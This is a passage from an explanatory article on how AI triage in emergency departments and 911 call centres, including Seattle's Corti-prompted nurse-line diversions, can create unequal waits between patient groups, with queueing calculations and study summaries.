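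These standards can conflict even when only two patients are waiting. Suppose one doctor is free in a department with a four-hour limit. One patient has a sprained ankle and has waited 3 hours and 55 minutes. The other arrived a minute ago with a suspected stroke. Each will take ten minutes. A doctor who goes by need sees the stroke patient first, and the ankle patient waits past the limit. Meeting the limit requires seeing the ankle patient first, which makes the stroke patient wait ten more minutes. Order of arrival also puts the ankle patient first. Equal waits for equal urgency doesn't settle the order, because the two patients are not equally urgent.

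### From an accuracy gap to a waiting gap

AI errors are a direct threat to equal waits for equal urgency. All groups share one queue, so a flagged case waits just as long whichever group it comes from, and so does an unflagged one. What differs is an urgent case's chance of being flagged. With W still the wait under first come, first served, the earlier formula for urgent cases gives each group's average, using the group's own sensitivity Se but the whole queue's flag rate q:

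U = W(1−ρSe)/(1−qρ).

In the running example, suppose two thirds of the urgent cases come from group A, where the sensitivity is 0.9, and one third from group B, where it is 0.6. The specificity is 0.9 for both. Overall sensitivity and the flag rate are still 0.8 and 17%, so urgent cases still wait 29.8 minutes on average. But group A's urgent cases wait an average of 20.2 minutes and group B's wait 48.9. A manager who saw only the overall figures could not tell this tool from one that served both groups equally well.

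The gap equals the difference in sensitivity multiplied by the extra time that an unflagged case waits, here 0.3 × 95.6 = 28.7 minutes. That extra time depends heavily on the load, so the same tool with the same error rates produces very different gaps:

| Load | Group A, urgent cases (minutes) | Group B, urgent cases (minutes) | Gap (minutes) | B's wait divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
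| 0.8 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 20.2 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 32.9 | 97.4 | 64.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 129.7 | 483.3 | 353.5 | 3.7 |

Staff who pilot the tool in a quiet department could find a gap of under two minutes and reasonably dismiss it. In a department at a load of 0.95, the same tool would make group B's urgent patients wait over an hour longer than group A's. As the load approaches 1, the ratio in the last column approaches 4, because the tool misses 40% of urgent cases in group B and 10% in group A.

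If a tool's sensitivity for a group is below the overall flag rate, that group waits longer than it would with no triage. At a flag rate of 17%, only a very poor tool would have a sensitivity that low for any group. But this could happen quite easily at a service that has lowered its threshold until it flags 45.5% of cases. At that flag rate, a group with a sensitivity of 0.4 would wait 97.5 minutes, compared with 90 under first come, first served.

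### Which part of the wait should be equal?

Averages also understate how long the unluckiest people wait. At a load of 0.9, if waits in the unflagged class are roughly exponential, the worst-off tenth of group A's urgent cases wait about two hours on average, and the worst-off tenth of group B's wait about four and a half. That gap is about two and a half hours, compared with 29 minutes between the groups' mean waits.

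One difficulty with equalising the worst waits instead of the average ones is that extreme waits are rare, so measuring them takes more data. In *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated ten policies serving two groups and compared three requirements: similar mean waits, similar 90th-percentile waits, and similar averages over the worst 10% of waits. They set all three to give up the same amount of performance, so with unlimited data it would not matter which one a manager chose. But when a few waits were extremely long, their method needed more than three times as much data under the worst-10% requirement as under the mean requirement to find the right policy 95% of the time.

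They found the same pattern in a simulated emergency department with twelve candidate policies. With 5,000 simulated days, they could reach the target of choosing correctly 85% of the time for mean waits, but not for the other two measures. A real department gets only 365 days of data a year and can run only one policy at a time. Strict limits make this harder, because the data needed grow with the inverse square of the distance between a policy's gap and the limit. If the rule allows a ten-minute gap between groups, confirming that a policy with a nine-minute gap complies takes about four times as much data as for one with an eight-minute gap.

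The equivalence of the three requirements depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that one group's waits have the same distribution as the other's, shifted by a constant. AI triage breaks this assumption because an accuracy gap sends more of one group into a much slower class, which lengthens the longest waits far more than the average. A service that checks only mean waits could therefore approve a tool that leaves a small share of one group waiting for hours.

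### Unequal waits without any errors

Groups can also wait unequally when the triage is perfect. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 15% of the first group's cases are urgent, compared with 5% of the second's. In the running example, the first group would wait an average of 85.5 minutes over all its cases and the second 94.5. By the standard of need, this difference is fair because the first group has more urgent cases.

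Moon and Guha study a harder version in which most people are never served, as happens at the back of a queue when the load stays above 1. They compare *hierarchical* prioritisation, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with *weighted* prioritisation, which gives each category a fixed share of the supply. Their example uses October 2024 data on the shelter population of a large North American city. The hierarchical rule houses families before single adults. Neither rule uses refugee status, but refugees do better because refugees and non-refugees divide differently between families and single adults.

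If there were enough housing for 5% of the people in shelters, the hierarchical rule would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of the others. That gap of about one percentage point may look small to an official, but it gives refugees a 26% better chance of being housed. Weighting families at 0.7 and single adults at 0.3 halves that advantage, to 13%, but houses some single adults ahead of families. If families really do need housing more urgently, that is a drawback rather than a correction. Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily, and they measured who gets housed rather than how long anyone waits.

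*Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) studies deadlines in a simulated electric-vehicle charging station with too few chargers. Most drivers need a little charging and have time to spare, while a disadvantaged 30% need a lot and have to leave soon. A standard scheduling rule picks whichever cars are worth most to the operator. The paper compares two corrections to this rule. One reserves 30% of the chargers for the disadvantaged drivers. The other raises those drivers' priority whenever too few of them leave fully charged, but only for cars that can still finish charging in time.

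The priority boost got more of the disadvantaged drivers charged than the reserved share did. A fixed share of service doesn't guarantee results for people who take longer to serve, and the same could be true of patients who need an interpreter. The boost reduced the operator's profit, but in a larger simulation with 80 parking spots the loss disappeared at about 50 chargers. The paper's opening demonstration of bias is less convincing because, as described, its disadvantaged jobs need at least seven time slots of charging and are due within five, so no schedule could finish them.

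### What equal service cost in New York

Liu and Garg give the most detailed estimate here of how much efficiency a service loses by insisting on equal treatment. Their study involves no AI. It examines how New York City's parks department inspects damaged or dangerous trees after residents report them. Their theory explains why pursuing efficiency alone produces unequal waits. If each borough has its own inspectors and the city wants the lowest total harm from delay, the time limit it should promise in each borough is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests there. A borough with a quarter as many requests as another, all equally risky, gets a limit twice as long, because spare capacity there helps fewer people.

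They then replayed 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 in a simulation, using the number of inspections the city actually managed each day. The policies they tested could change each borough's share of inspectors, the priority of each type of request, and which requests to drop. The burden of a request was its delay in days, or 100 days if nobody ever inspected it, weighted by the priority of that type of problem. Inequity was the difference between the best- and worst-served boroughs, added up over the types. These are the results relative to what the city really did:

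| Policy | Total burden | Inequity between boroughs |
|---|---|---|
| The city's actual inspections | 1 | 1 |
| Most efficient | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 0.447 |
| Most equitable | 0.902 | 0.426 |

The most equitable policy is 12.8% less efficient than the most efficient one and reduces inequity by 48.3%. The balanced policy achieves nearly all of that reduction and is only 1% less efficient. All three beat the city's actual record on both measures, and did so again on data from 2021 and 2022. Liu and Garg explain that long delays in one borough also make up a good part of the city's total burden, so reducing them improves both efficiency and equity. The exact figures depend on the chosen priority weights and the 100-day penalty, and the city would have to try such a policy to confirm them.

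### Remedies and who pays for them

In an **accumulating priority queue**, each case gains priority as it waits, at a rate set by its class, and the reviewer takes the case with the highest priority. If unflagged cases gain priority a tenth as fast as flagged ones, an unflagged case that has waited 100 minutes ranks level with a flagged case that has waited 10. Kleinrock proposed the idea in 1964. *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue* (Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins, 2013) derives the full distribution of waits in each class for a single server, and *A multi-class multi-server accumulating priority queue with application to health care* (Sharif, Stanford and colleagues, 2014) extends this to several servers. Hospitals need the full distribution, not just the average, because their targets usually limit how many patients in each class may wait too long.

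This scheme does little to narrow the gap in waits that an accuracy gap produces. By Kleinrock's formulas, the tenfold ratio cuts the average unflagged wait in the running example only from 106.3 minutes to 104.4, while the flagged wait rises from 10.6 to 19.8. Group A's urgent cases wait 28.3 minutes and group B's 53.6. The gap narrows by about three minutes, but both groups wait longer. Of the 106 minutes that a missed case waits, 90 come from the load and only 16 from being overtaken, so reducing overtaking can't help it much. The scheme is more useful where the AI flags most cases. At the laxest threshold in the earlier example, overtaking accounts for 252 of the 342 minutes waited at the back of the queue.

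**Maximum waits.** How reliably a queue meets a maximum wait depends on its spare capacity. In Liu and Garg's model, the share of cases that wait longer than z days is at most e^(−mz), where m is the queue's guaranteed inspections per day minus its arrivals per day. Keeping breaches below 5% therefore takes an m of about 3/z, and halving the limit doubles the spare capacity needed. If work arrives as fast as the staff can do it, they can't guarantee any limit, and the easy way to meet a target on long waits is to discard the oldest cases. A fair limit therefore has to count any case closed without review as a breach.

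**Group-specific thresholds.** The service could lower group B's threshold until sensitivity in that group is also 0.9. Suppose this cuts group B's specificity to 0.6 and group B makes up a third of all cases. The flag rate rises to 27%, and urgent cases in both groups wait 22.6 minutes. That wait is 26 minutes shorter than before for group B and about two and a half minutes longer for group A.

Most of the burden falls on people who aren't urgent. Before the change, non-urgent cases in both groups waited 97 minutes. Now group A's wait 108 minutes and group B's only 76, because the tool wrongly sends so many of group B's to the front of the queue. Closing the gap for urgent cases has therefore created a 32-minute gap for everyone else. That may be a good trade-off in an emergency department. In a queue for fraud investigations, the same change would flag 40% of group B's innocent claimants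 instead of 10%. It also requires the service to know which group each case belongs to. Improving the tool's accuracy for group B would avoid these problems, but it may require data that nobody has collected yet.

**Adding staff** narrows the gap without any change to the software. If another reviewer takes over a ninth of the cases, the load drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the gap drops from 28.7 minutes to 11.1, and both groups wait less. Liu and Garg likewise found much less conflict between equity and efficiency when they gave the city 25% more inspections, and adding chargers reduced the disparity in Sharma and Meshram's simulations. The drawback is the extra salary, which services often buy AI to avoid paying.

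### Does equalising waits delay sicker people?

Equalizing waits can hurt one group much more than it helps the other. Suppose that, instead of lowering group B's threshold, the service raises group A's until the tool catches only 60% of group A's urgent cases, as it already does for group B, and specificity for group A rises to 0.97. Urgent patients in both groups now wait 45.9 minutes, which is 26 minutes longer than before for group A and only three minutes shorter for group B.

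Philosophers call this *levelling down*. John and Millum illustrate it with two shoppers at a till, one who needs five minutes and one who needs one. If the slower shopper goes first, they finish after five and six minutes. If the quicker one goes first, they finish after one and six. The last shopper finishes at six minutes either way, so choosing the more equal result just adds four minutes to the total. Similarly, the most equal solution in Liu and Garg's theory may include needlessly long delays, added only to make a city's better-served boroughs wait as long as the others.

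The best reply is to aim to shorten the worst-off group's wait instead of narrowing the gap. By that standard, a wait of 22.6 minutes for both groups is clearly better than 45.9 minutes for both, although the gap is zero in each case. Where the gap comes from missed cases, catching them also means that sick people are seen sooner. Lowering group B's threshold made the two groups' waits equal and also cut the average wait for all urgent cases from 29.8 minutes to 22.6.

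The objection doesn't go away entirely, because group A's urgent patients still wait two and a half minutes longer than before, which could matter in a cardiac arrest. "Urgent" is also a broad label. If group A's urgent cases are on average more dangerous than group B's, equal waits would be wrong by the standard of need, and the service would have to divide urgent cases more finely before comparing the groups.

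## What has AI triage done in emergency call centres?

The best-documented case of AI triage on an emergency line is in Seattle, where the software is used to divert callers from the ambulance queue. Since December 2023, a program from the Danish company Corti has monitored every medical call to the Seattle Fire Department's 911 dispatchers. When it classes a problem as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas. Callers had no way of knowing this until June 2026, when Beekman revealed it in the Seattle Times article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026).

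### Why Seattle wanted to divert calls

The nurse line was in use before the prompts. Seattle received 44% more low-level medical calls in 2021 than in 2017, Beekman reports in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny*. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), was short of crews. Its contract required ambulances to reach more urgent callers within 11½ minutes and less urgent ones within an hour, at least 90% of the time. In 2021 the city charged AMR almost $1.4 million for late arrivals.

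In February 2022 Seattle began transferring some callers to nurses who work for AMR's parent company near Dallas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, book an Uber or order an ambulance. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year.

The department already had Corti's software by then. It had signed a data-sharing agreement with the company in 2019 and at first used the AI only to check completed calls for questions that dispatchers should have asked. Staff had time to review only a small percentage of calls themselves. Checking completed calls delays nobody, so this was much safer than the live prompts that followed.

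### What the prompts changed

The prompts sent more callers to the nurse line. A 2024 Corti press release quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, crediting the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers. The department later corrected the figure to 32%.

Neither number shows whether the extra transfers were good decisions. Transfers could have risen by 32% because the prompts stopped dispatchers from sending ambulances to people who only needed advice, or because the prompts diverted people who needed an ambulance. To find out which, the city would have to check what happened to the additional callers. In May 2026, the department had no figures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes.

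Sayre had also hoped the system would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. He told a symposium in 2025 that it hadn't, so two people with the same symptoms can still get different treatment depending on who picks up. Dispatchers are free to ignore the prompts, and perhaps those who already liked the nurse line followed them while the sceptics dismissed them. Sayre nevertheless considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

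### Most diverted callers still go to hospital

Dispatchers transferred about 7,400 calls to nurses in 2024, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026). AMR's figures show that 59% of the callers the nurses triaged (about 4,400) still went to hospital by ambulance, and 14% (about 1,000) went by ride-share. The remaining 27%, about 2,000 callers, avoided a hospital trip.

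Diverting callers to the nurse line saves an ambulance trip for about two in five of them, which helps a service that is short of ambulances. The other three in five return to the same fleet after speaking to a nurse, but with lower priority, so diversion in effect moves them down the queue.

When the nurse line opened, the city also amended AMR's contract to exempt nurse-ordered ambulances from response-time standards, and AMR's monthly reports to the city leave those trips out. There were more than 4,600 of them in 2025. AMR says it no longer pays late penalties on the calls that still have a time limit, and it credits the nurse line and better recruiting. But AMR could avoid those penalties even if waits for nurse-ordered ambulances had become very long, just as the manager in the earlier example saw nothing wrong while the backlog of ordinary cases grew.

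By a rough estimate, the AI's prompts moved a little over 1,000 people a year who needed an ambulance from a queue with a one-hour limit to one with no limit. This assumes that the 7,400 transfers in 2024 include the whole 32% rise, so that about 1,800 of them are additional, and that 59% of those callers needed an ambulance too. The true number could be lower, since the additional callers may have had milder problems than the rest.

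### Ten hours without re-triage

The worst known outcome on the nurse line came 20 months before the AI prompts began, so Corti's software had no part in it. It is still relevant because the prompts now send more people to the same line, under the same contract terms.

On the afternoon of April 8, 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 with severe knee pain. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, where she said that her pain was 10 out of 10 and that she had been stuck in bed all day. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours, but didn't ask about her medical history, which included a heart attack.

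Hogan then called 911 four more times:

| Time | What Hogan reported or asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4:26 p.m. | She could not walk to the door to let the crew in | An ambulance would come as soon as possible |
| 4:55 p.m. | She was in too much pain to wait for hours | Three to four hours; the dispatcher suggested a ride or a cab |
| 5:25 p.m. | She had congestive heart failure; would that move her up? | "We're not going to play that game" |
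| 8:28 p.m. | She was still in a lot of pain and wanted an arrival time | Another 60 to 90 minutes |

An ambulance reached her building more than ten hours after her first call. She didn't answer her phone, and the crew left after three minutes. Her body was in her apartment for six weeks before it was found.

This was a failure of *re-triage*, which means reassessing a waiting case's urgency after a set time or when new information arrives. Her first assessment might have been defensible for knee pain. But by 5:25 she had reported a serious heart condition, and nobody reassessed her. The nurse line had no number she could call back, so she could only redial 911, where dispatchers treated her calls as questions about when the ambulance would arrive. By the time she received the voicemail saying her ambulance was on its way, AMR had sent ambulances to three dozen people who had called 911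 after her and had not gone through the nurse line.

Beekman's *Seattle patient's 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems* describes other cities' safeguards against this. In Fort Worth, Texas, repeated calls or an unexpected ambulance delay automatically triggered an upgraded response, which could be another call with a nurse or a paramedic visit. Washington, D.C., keeps its time standards for these patients and requires a nurse inside its 911 centre. Vancouver, Washington, uses AMR, as Seattle does, but tracks the waits and can penalise the company for delays. Seattle had none of these protections. Spokane also exempts nurse-ordered ambulances from strict time limits.

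An even simpler rule would be to meet the nurse's deadline. Amber Sabbatini, who researches emergency care at the University of Washington, argues that if the service's staff say a patient needs care within a certain time, the patient should get it by then. Under that rule, Hogan's ambulance would have been due at about 8:20 p.m., shortly before her last call.

The wait's role in her death is disputed. There was no autopsy, and the medical examiner gave the cause of death as probable heart disease. Her phone records show calls to a bank and a clinic on April 10, which suggests she survived the night. Medical experts for her estate said lying immobilised probably worsened her heart problems. Experts for the city and AMR said the response to her knee pain was appropriate.

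The city and AMR denied the wrongful-death claims. A judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and found that the city had owed Hogan a duty of care. In the summer of 2026, her estate dropped the city from the case and settled with AMR hours later on confidential terms (Beekman, 2026, *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*). The case ended without a trial, which might have resolved the question of cause.

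### The department's defence and the city's response

The Fire Department's main defence of the AI is that dispatchers make every decision. The department doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt, and says it has been conservative in limiting live prompts to the nurse line. Corti says its role is to support dispatchers, and that it can't use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. The department and AMR also cite a later safeguard in the nurses, who can send a caller back to 911 if they think the case needs an immediate response.

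The first argument addresses the fear that software alone is turning people away, but it doesn't show that the transfers are right. The department itself credits the prompts with the rise in transfers, so they clearly influence dispatchers. It is also hard to judge how well the safeguard works. AMR says nurses rarely send callers back, which could mean that dispatchers rarely transfer the wrong people, or that the nurses, who can't see or examine anyone, miss the mistakes.

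The case for the nurse line itself is stronger. Ambulances are scarce, many callers have minor problems, and an ambulance that is taking someone with a sore throat to hospital can't go to a heart attack. Even the critics Beekman interviewed mostly supported nurse lines in principle, but they objected to running one without recording how long people wait.

Several officials apparently didn't know that the city had stopped. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022 and supported the nurse line, said in Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that she would have objected to the change. Tim Burgess, a deputy mayor at the time, hadn't known either and called it a mistake. In September 2025, the city signed a new five-year contract with the same exemption.

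The council questioned the department in September 2026. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, acknowledged that the department wasn't tracking the transferred calls. He said these callers had low-level problems and "are now out of our system". The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track the waits and consider time limits. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that AMR would have to agree to that and that the city hadn't yet asked. Officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI's effectiveness, but gave no details.

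In November, it emerged that a city technology officer had warned the Fire Department in 2019, before any of this began, that AI on medical calls could be biased. She had recommended precautions, including telling the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere", in the words of The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), and its publication led experts to call for the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. The city had also never reviewed the software under its surveillance ordinance.

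The concern raised in the memo is plausible. Scoggins told the council that the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone, all of which vary with accent, fluency and speech impairments. Illness can affect them too, since a stroke can slur speech. If the software mistakes one group's emergencies for minor problems more often, people in that group will wait longer for help, as in the previous section, but here the slower queue has no time limit. Nobody has published the error rates needed to tell whether this is happening.

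### When better detection didn't help dispatchers

Corti became known in emergency dispatch for a different task, recognising cardiac arrest over the phone. Survival depends on starting chest compressions within minutes. A dispatcher can talk a bystander through them, but must first realise that the patient's heart has stopped, which can be hard when the caller says only that someone has collapsed and is breathing strangely.

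In 2019, Stig Blomberg and colleagues in Copenhagen published *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*. They ran the software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests, and compared it with what the dispatchers had done at the time:

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 72.5% | 84.1% |
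| Other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

The software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and found them ten seconds sooner. But it also raised more than twice as many false alarms, about 2,900 compared with 1,300. Its specificity was only 1.5 percentage points lower, but that difference applied to more than 107,000 calls.

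The same group then tested whether alerts would help dispatchers during live calls, in a randomised trial published in 2021. The software monitored 169,049 calls and classified 5,242 of them as suspected cardiac arrests. The trial randomly assigned whether the dispatcher saw an alert for each of these calls. When the patient was in cardiac arrest, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest in 296 of 318 cases (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant.

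The software outperformed dispatchers but made little difference to them, mainly because dispatchers without alerts already recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests that it caught. An alert can only help with an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed, so even if dispatchers had followed every correct alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points, and it rose by 2.6.

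Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Only 654 of the 5,242 suspected arrests were real, so seven out of eight alerts would have been wrong. After a run of false alarms, a dispatcher may not act on a correct alert.

Alerts may still be useful. The trial had so few missed arrests in either group that its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, and a gain of 7 points would save lives. But the trial does show that comparing software with people on recordings can be misleading if the comparison assumes that people will adopt the software's answers.

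Later work in Sweden has the same limitation. In 2021 Fredrik Byrsell and colleagues ran a model on recordings of 851 cardiac-arrest calls. The model recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers, but by the end of the call the figures were 86% and 84%. If the model's advantage is mostly speed, the value of an alert depends on how much sooner a bystander starts compressions, and a study of recordings can't measure that.

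Cardiac arrest is also unusually easy to study, because an ambulance normally goes to a collapsed patient anyway and the crew finds out whether the dispatcher was right. On Seattle's nurse line, a wrong transfer can go unnoticed. The city could still use the trial's design by hiding a random half of the prompts and comparing what happens to the two groups of callers, but it would have to start recording how long they wait.

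### Sending the nearest ambulance to the wrong call

False alarms on an emergency line use up ambulances as well as dispatchers' attention. The reviewers in earlier sections were interchangeable, but ambulances are in different places, and sending one leaves its neighbourhood without cover.

Laura McLay and Maria Mayorga studied this problem in 2013, in *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors in patient priorities*. To illustrate, suppose a county has one ambulance in the north and one in the south. Each can reach its own half in 5 minutes and the other half in 15, and patients in a life-threatening condition need help within 9. Each trip keeps an ambulance busy for an hour. In any hour, the chance of a life-threatening call is 20% in the north and 10% in the south.

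A call comes in from the north, with probability p of being life-threatening. The northern ambulance would arrive in time, but sending it leaves the north uncovered for an hour, with a 20% chance that another patient there will need it. Sending the southern ambulance leaves the south uncovered instead, where that chance is only 10%, but the current patient waits 15 minutes. Ignoring the small chance of several emergencies at once, the expected number of life-threatening calls reached late is 0.2 if the northern ambulance goes and p + 0.1 if the southern one does. The nearest ambulance should therefore go only if p is above 10%.

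If a dispatcher mistakes a minor injury for an emergency and sends the northern ambulance, the chance of a late response to a later life-threatening call doubles from 10% to 20%, so the person harmed is someone who hasn't called yet. If the dispatcher mistakes an emergency for a minor call and sends the southern ambulance, the patient waits ten minutes longer than necessary.

The accuracy of the triage also affects which ambulance to send to calls it labels minor. If only 2% of these calls are life-threatening, the dispatcher should send the distant ambulance. If the triage is less accurate and 12% are life-threatening, the dispatcher should send the nearest one to these calls too, so the label no longer affects the choice. A cardiac-arrest alert that is right one time in eight, as in Copenhagen, would by itself only just justify sending the nearest ambulance. But the dispatcher also hears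 the call, and delay does more harm in a cardiac arrest than in most other emergencies.

McLay and Mayorga's model makes this kind of calculation for a whole fleet. For each call, it uses the ambulances available, the patient's location and the apparent urgency to select the ambulance that will maximise the number of truly high-risk patients reached in time over the long run. McLay and Mayorga compared two ways of handling classification errors, one that over-responds to the apparent risk and one that under-responds, with the rule of sending the closest ambulance, which is not always the best choice.

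The model's objective counts only truly high-risk patients, so a low-risk patient's wait doesn't affect it, however long that wait gets. A service that used such a model would need a separate maximum wait to protect low-risk patients.

### AI agents on non-emergency lines

On some non-emergency lines, AI talks to callers directly. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, an agent called Ava, made by Aurelian, answers these calls and ranks them by urgency. Kitsap County has also put an agent on its line, and GeekWire reports that Washington's Tri-Cities area has launched a similar system. A regional centre in Massachusetts plans to introduce one in phases, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

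The queueing case for these agents is quite strong. The same people often answer emergency and non-emergency lines, so a noise complaint adds to the workload of the staff who take emergency calls. Aurelian's Keenan says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* that waits on non-emergency lines can reach 40 minutes. He says the product began with a hair salon owner who got tired of waiting to report a traffic problem, hung up and dialled 911. A slow non-emergency line can therefore add work to the emergency line, and answering it faster should help callers on both.

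Much less is public about the agents' mistakes. Centres and vendors tend to publicise the share of calls that the AI handles, such as the 40% in Jefferson County, Colorado. An agent could raise that share by keeping calls that it should have passed to a person. Neither Aurelian's claims about Ava nor the other centres' announcements include the number of real emergencies that the agent fails to recognise, which is the most important figure for safety.

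Such failures could be serious even if they were rare. Suppose a line gets 1,000 calls a day, five of them real emergencies, and the agent recognises 95% of those. It would miss one about every four days. A supervisor who listened to 50 randomly chosen calls a day would hear a missed emergency about once every 80 days, by which time the agent would have missed around 20.

Unlike Hogan, callers can hang up and dial 911, which protects them if they know the situation is an emergency. But someone who calls the non-emergency line about what seems like indigestion, and is actually having a heart attack, has no reason to call 911 instead.

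## Does AI triage treat emergency department patients alike?

Seattle doesn't track the callers it diverts, so the city can't tell which of them needed help sooner. Emergency departments keep better records. If a patient needed a breathing tube within an hour of arriving, the case was urgent, even if the triage nurse judged otherwise. Researchers have used such records to check how often nurses and AI get triage wrong, and for which patients. The nurses' results are the standard an AI tool has to beat.

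### How often nurses misjudge urgency

More than 70% of American emergency departments sort patients with the *Emergency Severity Index* (ESI), a five-level scale. Level 1 is for patients who need lifesaving treatment immediately, and level 2 is for others at high risk. Nurses divide the rest by how many kinds of resource they expect each patient to need, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Levels 1 and 2 roughly correspond to the flagged cases in earlier sections.

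Nurses choose the level from vital signs and their own judgment, usually before anyone has run a test. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) checked these choices for 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California. A panel of doctors and nurses first agreed which later events would show that a level was wrong. For instance, they counted it as under-triage if a level 3 patient needed a critical intervention, and as over-triage if a level 2 patient used fewer than two kinds of resource.

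By these definitions, the nurses mis-triaged 32% of visits, over-triaging 29% and under-triaging 3%. The total overstates how poorly they did, because the panel's rules use hindsight. A patient whose alarming symptoms needed only one test counts as over-triaged, even if the nurse was right to worry. Sax and colleagues classed only a third of the under-triage as meaningful, or about one in 90 of all visits.

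The figures for the sickest patients are more worrying. Nurses put 66% of critically ill patients in level 1 or 2, with a specificity of 83%. About 18% of all patients were in those two levels. These figures imply that about 30 patients in 1,000 were critically ill, and that nurses put 20 of them in the top two levels, alongside around 160 less sick patients, and the other 10 in lower levels. Nurses missed some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs, placing them at level 4.

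Even so, a sensitivity of 66% is far above a flag rate of 18%. In a queue like the running example, triage with these rates would roughly halve critically ill patients' average wait compared with first come, first served. A vendor who compares an AI tool with no triage is therefore giving it an easy test.

### Whom the nurses missed

After adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged and 5% more likely to be over-triaged. Both can be true because nurses can make more errors in each direction for the same group. Before adjustment, under-triage affected 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of white patients'. Patients taking insulin or sulfonylureas, which lower blood sugar, had a 30% higher risk of under-triage than other patients.

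Women were 19% less likely than men to be under-triaged. This is surprising given the evidence, reviewed in *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), that women with heart attacks and related conditions wait longer for evaluation and get less thorough tests than men.

One possible explanation is that the Kaiser study judges urgency by the treatment patients received. If both the nurse and the doctor miss a woman's heart attack, she gets no critical intervention, and her visit counts as correctly triaged. A group that doctors under-treat can therefore look well triaged. The same problem could make the gap for Black patients look smaller than it is. A study by Schrader and Lewis, which Young and Matthews cite, compared matched cases instead and found that African American patients received less urgent scores and waited longer than white patients.

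### AI advice in a working department

Perhaps the most encouraging evidence for AI triage comes from Taylor and colleagues, who evaluated software that a hospital introduced to advise nurses as they triaged real patients. According to Xi's (2026) summary, *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, nurses with the software identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

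The first result is what a good triage tool should achieve. The second probably wasn't due to reordering alone, which can't shorten the average wait if all cases take equally long. Perhaps the tool also helped nurses send simple cases to a separate fast track, which is a form of diversion, or perhaps the department was less busy.

Comparing a department before and after it adopts a tool can't separate these explanations. If about 2% fewer patients came, the load in the running example would fall from 0.9 to 0.88 and the average wait would drop from 90 minutes to 73, with no AI involved. New staff or extra beds could have a similar effect. A hospital could rule out most of these other causes by showing nurses the tool's advice on randomly chosen days and hiding it on the others.

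Overall sensitivity can also improve while one group does worse. Suppose that nurses on their own caught 70% of urgent cases in both groups of the earlier example. A tool that raised this to 90% for group A and lowered it to 60% for group B would raise overall sensitivity to 80%, and would look like a success in the evaluation. Evaluators need results for each group to rule this out.

### Changing one detail and asking again

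Researchers have also tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on emergency department records. In 2024, a team at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-4 10,000 pairs of visits and asked which patient was sicker. It was right 89% of the time, according to *Can AI triage emergency room patients?* in Becker's Hospital Review. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and physicians scored 86%.

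The usual way to test whether a model treats groups alike is to change one attribute of a patient's record, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. High accuracy doesn't show equal treatment. Comparing the urgency levels the model gives men and women isn't enough either, because men should get more urgent levels on average if they arrive with more severe injuries.

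*EQUITRIAGE* applied this test to gender using 9,346 records from a Boston hospital. Young and Matthews turned each record into a short description with the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contained no names, so they added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race. They then made a copy of each description with the opposite gender and a matching name. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, becomes DeShawn, a man with the same age, symptoms and vital signs. Each model assigned an ESI level to both versions, and the researchers counted the pairs that got different levels.

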